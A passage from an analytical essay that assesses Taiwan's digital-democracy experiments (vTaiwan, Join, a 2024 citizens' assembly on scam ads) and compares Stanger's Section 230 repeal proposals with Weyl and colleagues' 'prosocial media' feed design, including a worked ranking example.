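vTaiwan's later record is weaker than its reputation. In 2018 its website listed 26 cases and said that 80 percent had led to "decisive government action". By the time of Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, these had become 26 pieces of legislation. Weyl and Tang, in the excerpts that Kramer, in *How Taiwan is leading the way in digital democracy*, selected, count 28 issues and about 200,000 users. But People Powered gives 200,000 as the size of vTaiwan's mailing list in 2020, and plenty of people on a mailing list never do anything.

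One of the 26 cases concerned online alcohol sales. About 450 people took part and agreed on rules to stop children buying alcohol, and the government put the rules in a bill. A new government then withdrew every pending bill, and this one never became law. Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create vTaiwan, called the platform "a tiger without teeth". Noveck's *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* quotes him as saying later that nobody had used it for a major decision since 2018. Volunteers now run it without direct government support, and about 50 people attend each event.

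The government's own petition site, Join, has reached far more people, with nearly five million users by 2018. When a petition passes 5,000 signatures, any agency that has agreed to take part must answer it point by point.

Taiwan has also tried inviting people at random. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, organisers of a March 2024 assembly sent 200,000 text messages, received 1,760 valid responses and chose people to match the population by age, sex and region. The 447 people who attended met online in small groups, using Stanford's video platform rather than Polis, and discussed how large platforms should use AI against false information.

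In Tang's account, more than 85 percent of the assembly liked a package of measures against scam advertisements, the package became law two months later, and deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94 percent in 2025. Tang's timeline is slightly off. The Taipei Times (2024) reports that the Cabinet approved the fraud bill in May, and Chung (2024), in *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*, reports that it passed in July. The ministry says only that the assembly's opinions would "correspond to" the draft law, so they may have helped a bill that was already in progress.

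Fraud does seem to have fallen. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department centre for security studies, reports that losses from online scams halved in a year. It credits a wider government campaign that included AI detection and a site for reporting scams. The government also fined Meta NT$16 million (about US$533,000) under the new law, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Tang calls the problem "all but solved", but the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026) says that Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and July 2026, which suggests that the problem persists. vTaiwan's volunteers held an event about the law because they thought legislators had neglected its effects on human rights.

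Tang says in an interview on archive.tw that the Japanese engineer and novelist Takahiro Anno read *Plurality*, ran for office on its ideas and won a seat in Japan's upper house in 2025, while his party, Team Mirai, took more than 2 percent of the national vote. RadicalxChange puts the party's 2026 result at eleven of the 465 seats in the lower house, which would be a big advance but still a small share. Both figures come from the movement, but election results are easy to check. It is harder to know whether people voted for the party because they liked its methods or because they liked a young engineer from outside the old parties.

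### Tools and politics

One objection is that participants aren't typical. The median conversation in Gelauff's study had 332 participants, and vTaiwan's participants are mostly educated and between 20 and 40. Small and colleagues say that the Uber consultation drew as many people as an opinion poll, but a good poll is reliable because of how it picks people. Random invitations help, but fewer than 1 percent of the text messages in 2024 produced a valid response, and matching for age and sex can't remove the difference between people who answer such messages and people who don't.

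This makes it harder to fix the other obvious problem, that governments can ignore the results. Noveck notes that only one of the 28,000 proposals Madrid residents submitted to a similar site became policy. Making the results binding would prevent this, but a few hundred volunteers have no right to make law for everyone else. Join's requirement that the government reply is a sensible compromise.

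In the same interview, Tang claims less for these methods than the book does, saying that they add little unless an issue is urgent or nobody knows who should handle it. Tang also recalls that President Ma's approval rating was 9 percent in 2014, so almost anything with more public support met little resistance. If so, the tools work best when a government is desperate, and popular governments don't need them.

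The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han make a deeper objection in "AI and Democratic Publics", an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to deliberation among people who meet only briefly. In their view, democracy depends more on lasting groups, such as parties, unions and churches, whose members learn to bargain because they will meet again. Their example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes mosques, churches and childcare centres. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, some members were furious and others approved. The coalition held together because its leaders had spent years negotiating with one another, and in 2023 it helped pass a large package of social legislation.

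Farrell and Han accept that deliberation can supplement this kind of politics, and that AI might help organised groups find common purpose. Weyl and Tang could add that Polis may help people with similar views find each other and organise. But Taiwan's history mostly supports Farrell and Han. The vTaiwan process grew out of g0v and the Sunflower Movement, which already had organisers, skills and the government's attention, and vTaiwan faded when politicians lost interest.

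Weyl probably wouldn't object to much of this. *Can Big Tech Serve Democracy?* (Farrell and Weyl, 2021), a review of two books on technology and democracy, has the line "New tools and technology policy might help, but politics come first" beneath its title.

Stanger's view of the tools is less clear, because neither her panel with Weyl nor the roadmap she signed commits her to a position on Polis or quadratic voting. Ohlhaver, who belongs to the same Harvard network, is enthusiastic about Polis, but she doesn't speak for Stanger. The part of Taiwan's experience closest to Stanger's own work is the fraud law, because it makes platforms responsible for other people's advertisements.

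## Two remedies for the online public sphere

American law, unlike Taiwan's fraud law, mostly protects platforms from responsibility for what other people post, and Stanger wants Congress to remove that protection. Weyl, Tang and four co-authors have instead designed a different kind of social media feed. Both proposals aim to repair the public sphere, the places, now largely online, where citizens learn about and debate public affairs.

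### What Section 230 protects

Suppose someone falsely writes on Facebook that a dentist steals from her patients. The dentist can sue the author, but Section 230 will normally stop her from suing Facebook, because courts may not treat a platform as the "publisher or speaker" of what someone else posts. If a newspaper printed the same accusation in a reader's letter, she could sue the newspaper. Section 230 also lets platforms take down posts they object to. According to *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230*, an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, no other statute has affected the internet as much.

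In *The First Amendment Meets the Virtual Public Square*, a *Daedalus* essay, Stanger (2024) accepts that the law encouraged innovation, as Congress wanted, but objects to what platforms became. A newspaper chose what to print, took responsibility for it and gave every reader the same pages. A platform doesn't write the posts, but its algorithm decides who sees each one, and the company takes no legal responsibility for the results.

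In her *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2024) for a House committee, Stanger connects this to money. Online services were free to users, so companies sold advertising, which pays best when people stay on the site. The companies therefore tuned their algorithms for engagement, and anger proved very engaging. A company earns money from a vicious post that holds a million people's attention, and Section 230 keeps the legal cost close to zero.

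The First Amendment doesn't protect users either. It stops the government from censoring people, but it doesn't stop a company from deleting a post or showing it to nobody. Stanger gives examples of companies using this freedom badly. Twitter suspended an account that repeated President Trump's tweets word for word, but didn't suspend his. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook took emergency measures against inflammatory content, but within weeks its growth team was asking to drop them because they slowed membership growth.

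Even people whose posts stay up have to tailor them to the algorithm if they want anyone to see them. Stanger said in her testimony, as she and Lanier had written in *Wired*, that it was as if the Constitution had made citizens speak through actors or lawyers who answered to the Dutch East India Company.

By December 2025, when she lectured at Harvard, Stanger was calling the companies "digital sovereigns", which hold something like a government's power without its constitutional duties. The phrase is a bit strong, since no platform can jail anyone and users may leave, though leaving is hard when their friends and customers stay. In a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, she argued more usefully that the companies have an obvious conflict of interest because they compete in a market, govern huge online territories and build the algorithms that shape debate, all at the same time. Her book, *Who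 Elected Big Tech?*, now has the subtitle *How Your Phone Hijacked the Constitution* and is due in June 2027, two years later than she once expected.

### What Stanger expects after repeal

In April 2024, Stanger told Congress that repealing Section 230 was simple, since "all it takes is deleting twenty-six words". She expected many lawsuits at first. Judges would then have to work out how defamation, incitement and the other old exceptions to free speech apply online, a task the law has mostly spared them. She asked Congress to protect companies that make reasonable efforts, without requiring them to be perfect.

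Stanger's main hope is to slow virality. One person shouting a threat in the street is unpleasant, but a million people threatening someone's family can silence that person. She thinks the law can restrain virality without suppressing ideas, just as it bans Ponzi schemes without banning investment. She also expects people to move to smaller, linked networks such as Mastodon. Better online discussion might improve AI too, because models learn from what people write online, and much of that is poor.

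Repeal wouldn't make the First Amendment apply to companies, although Stanger says in her testimony that they would then "need only uphold the First Amendment". Repeal would only let people sue companies under ordinary laws, such as those against defamation. Most hateful or misleading posts are legal, so a platform could go on promoting them. And if platforms did adopt the First Amendment as their rule, they would have to leave up much of what Stanger wants them to stop spreading.

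Six months later, in *Sunset and Renew*, Stanger, Lanier and Tang wrote that repeal alone was "insufficient". They want a new law that protects what people say but not what an algorithm does to spread it. In the dentist's case, Facebook would presumably be protected if it just showed the accusation to the author's friends, but the dentist could sue it for spreading the post if its algorithm pushed it to a million strangers because they kept reading. Wikipedia and public libraries would keep their protection because they don't sell virality.

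This is a better proposal than plain repeal, but the line is harder to draw than Stanger and colleagues suggest. They think services that rank posts for engagement are easy to identify because companies openly advertise the practice, but companies could stop advertising it. Search engines and newspapers' lists of most-read articles also show people what others have clicked on, and Congress would have to decide whether they count.

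Stanger would change more than liability. In *Policy 101*, a short primer, Stanger, Nazir and Hubbard recommend letting users take their data and contacts to another platform, and investing in online services that don't depend on maximising profit. In her *Daedalus* essay, Stanger suggests that assemblies representative of all Americans should oversee content moderation, which sounds similar to Taiwan's assembly on false information.

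### Would platforms remove too much?

Opponents of repeal think Section 230 is useful mainly because it ends weak lawsuits early. Techdirt, a technology blog that defends the law, estimates that getting a case dismissed under Section 230 usually costs $50,000 to $100,000, while winning on First Amendment grounds costs perhaps $5 million to $10 million. Without Section 230, a platform that expects to win may still delete a post to avoid the legal costs. Facebook might delete the accusation against the dentist even if it were true, because it would have little to gain from investigating.

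Stanger replies that users could sue for breach of contract if a platform censored them for political reasons. That is weak protection, since platforms write the contracts and few people would go to court over a deleted post. Some critics worry that gay teenagers and other isolated people would lose places to meet, and she answers that large platforms full of trolls are poor meeting places anyway. She also asks whether frivolous lawsuits are worse than letting companies knowingly endanger teenagers. This is her best reply, though it supports suits over addictive design better than suits over individual posts.

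The other common objection is that repeal would favour large firms. A commission convened by Lee Bollinger and Geoffrey Stone came to this conclusion in 2022 and preferred to keep the shield for platforms that joined a self-regulatory body under a new federal agency. Stanger answers that generative AI can now help small sites with moderation, and that they have less content to check. She may be right about moderation, but small sites would still have to pay legal fees, and a $5 million case that is trivial for Meta could close a start-up.

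The courts are already weakening Section 230. Masnick and Beadon report in *section 230*, Techdirt's running coverage of the law, that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in August 2026 that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from lawsuits. If a trial judge refuses to dismiss a case, Meta and TikTok must now defend it to the end before they can appeal on this point. More than 3,000 lawsuits can go ahead as a result. Mike Masnick, who wrote the post, thinks the court removed the part of the law that mattered. The ruling may show whether platforms delete more when lawsuits become harder to stop.

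Congress has been slower. In 2024 Stanger supported a House bill to end Section 230 on December 31, 2025, but the law was still in force after that date. Two weeks before the deadline, ten senators from both parties introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. In *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), a statement from Senator Dick Durbin's office, the sponsors say they want to force companies to negotiate. Even if the bill became law in December 2026, Section 230 would stay in force until December 2028. The Office of Congresswoman Harriet Hageman has announced a House bill that would also use an expiry date to force reform.

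Bills to protect children have advanced further. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the House has passed one package and a Senate committee has approved four rival proposals on addictive design and AI chatbots. But in October 2026 Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track the Kids Online Safety Act in the Senate, according to Charles's *Rand Paul Blocks Bipartisan Senate Push to Fast-Track Federal Online Censorship Legislation* (2026).

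### A feed that shows who agrees

In *Prosocial Media*, Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) doubt that advertising is the root of the problem, because it also paid for the newspapers and broadcasters of the last century. They think the difference now is that each person gets a private selection of posts and can't tell who else has seen them or agreed with them. Someone whose feed is full of one opinion may think the whole country shares it.

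Weyl had already worked on this problem in *Plural Publics* (Jain, Siddarth and Weyl 2023), which defines context as background that the members of a group know, know that the others know, and so on. A grim joke among nurses works because each nurse knows what the others have seen. If a screenshot of the joke reaches patients, who lack that background, they may think the nurses are cruel. Researchers call this loss of shared context "context collapse".

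Jain and colleagues want people to have many "publics", each a channel where they can trust others to read a message in its context. They think this matters more to democracy than individual privacy does, because dictators tolerate people who keep secrets alone but fear people who organise. Even group chats fall short, because members can forward messages and nobody knows how many of the others are paying attention.

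Prosocial media would build this shared knowledge into a feed. The platform first infers communities from the groups people join, the accounts they follow, the posts they like, the videos they watch and the comments they write. A person can belong to several. A community becomes active when the platform accepts somebody as its representative and enough members agree to join. The council might represent a town, while a loose movement such as #MeToo might have to wait for someone to offer to represent it.

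The platform then labels each post. If a post unites one of the reader's communities, the label might be "Americans agree on". If it represents one side of a dispute, the label might be "Americans are debating", with a link to the other side. To tell the difference, the platform needs to know what people dislike as well as what they like, so it might add a thumbs-down button. Weyl and colleagues take the distinction from the Hutchins Commission, which in 1947 urged American newspapers to separate news that a diverse society could agree on from opinion that divided it.

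The labels also affect the ranking. A post's score in each community is the community's interest in it multiplied by either how well it unites the community or how strongly it represents a side, whichever is larger. The platform adds up these scores, giving more weight to communities the reader cares about and to those that have paid for it, then adds a score for how well the post fits the reader's own mix of loyalties. Each post gets attention in proportion to its total score.

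Suppose Maya belongs to her town and to a parents' group, and cares twice as much about the group. A neighbour proposes closing the street outside the school to cars each morning. The parents like the idea, but the town is split. At the same time, a rumour about a film star interests more people without uniting anyone or representing a side. With invented numbers, and leaving out Maya's personal score, the result might be:

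| Post | Town's score | Parents' score | Total for Maya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street closure | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 | 0.40 + 2 × 0.60 = 1.60 |
| Film star rumour | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.09 + 2 × 0.09 = 0.27 |

The street closure gets about six times as much of Maya's attention as the rumour. She sees that the parents agree on it and that the town is debating it, and she can click through to posts from drivers who object.

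Under this formula, however, a post can score highly either by uniting a community or by typifying one side of it, so a furious attack on cyclists could rank as high as a compromise. Weyl and colleagues rely on similar posts from the other side for balance, but the platform would supply these only "where possible".

Communities pay for much of this. If the council doubled the town's weight, the town would contribute 0.80 to the street closure's score instead of 0.40. The council would then pay as posts that mattered to the town appeared in people's feeds. Maya could also subscribe to give her personal score more weight, and she or the council could accept advertising instead of paying. The money would go to the platform and the people who wrote the posts. The neighbour would also earn standing in the community, which she could spend to get her next post noticed.

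Attention is limited, so a community that gains more of it takes it from others, and rich employers, churches and governments could buy more. Weyl and colleagues want to help poorer communities take part, and would let members vote out a bad representative. But they also suggest that a government's communications office could represent a whole country. Stanger would probably worry as much about a state paying to show citizens what unites them as about a company profiting from division.

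### Would it work?

Platforms make a lot of money from engagement and have no obvious reason to stop pursuing it. Weyl and colleagues suggest starting with workplace platforms, which already sell services to employers. An employer might pay for a feed that helped its departments understand each other, and could check whether productivity rose. Their examples are LinkedIn, GitHub and Teams. They disclose that Microsoft owns all three and employs Weyl. On X or Threads, they would show the labels to only some users and measure whether those users became better at judging what other people think.

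In their 2025 paper, Weyl and colleagues call the design speculative and untested, and say they haven't specified it in enough detail to build a prototype. Parts of it already exist. X's Community Notes uses bridging to choose the explanatory notes that appear under posts, but that is a much smaller job than ranking a whole feed and charging for it. Weyl and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether enough communities would pay, and that few people use the controls platforms offer now.

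The labels could also do harm. A platform might infer a user's religion or sexuality from what she watches, and a community's name on her screen could reveal it to anyone looking over her shoulder. Weyl and his co-authors would ask people before adding them to a community, keep individual data inside the platform and let people hide some memberships from other communities. These are good precautions, but an invitation to join a gay community already reveals the platform's guess.

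Labels might also turn loose differences into opposing camps. The reply is that people who belong to many overlapping communities are harder to split in two. That is plausible if the software finds real communities, but Polis always looks for at least two groups. A feed that did the same could label millions of people every day as being on one side of a dispute. Strong communities can also do harm. Weyl and colleagues cite evidence that the Nazi party tended to take hold fastest in the parts of Weimar Germany with the strongest social ties.

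### Could the two remedies work together?

In her *Daedalus* essay, Stanger thanks Weyl for showing her a 1979 chapter by the internet pioneer J. C. R. Licklider and quotes its call for "unambiguously prosocial technology". Weyl and colleagues cite *Sunset and Renew* as a proposal for softer liability when algorithms amplify harmful posts. The main target in both papers is what platforms spread, rather than what people say.

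Neither paper works out whether liability would push platforms towards prosocial media. Liability could help by making engagement ranking more expensive, but platforms have cheaper ways to reduce the risk of being sued, such as showing posts in chronological order or banning whole topics. Congress could offer protection from lawsuits to feeds that unite people, but then judges or regulators would have to decide which feeds qualify.

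Plain repeal of Section 230 could even endanger prosocial media. Suppose the false story about the dentist spreads through her town and nearly everyone believes it. The formula would rate it an excellent bridging post, so the platform would rank it highly and label it as something the town agrees on. The dentist could argue that the platform had promoted a lie. The label would make things worse for the platform, because Section 230 covers only content that others provide. The platform wrote the label itself, so it might be open to a lawsuit even today. In Techdirt's view, a feed is a website's opinion about what people want to see, and the First Amendment protects opinions. The platform might well win on that basis, but only after paying to defend the case.

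The new law that Stanger, Lanier and Tang want might not protect a prosocial feed either. It would protect services that don't rank posts for engagement, but a prosocial feed takes account of interest and sells prominence. Weyl and colleagues would make platforms responsible for the algorithm, communities for their settings and users for their posts. A national broadcaster could handle that responsibility, but a parents' group might need a lawyer.

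They also warn that top-down rules often do "significant collateral damage to lawful speech", which is close to what Stanger's critics say about repeal. Tang signed this warning a few months after signing the call for a new liability law. The two positions are compatible only if Congress can write a law that covers feeds ranked by engagement and no others.
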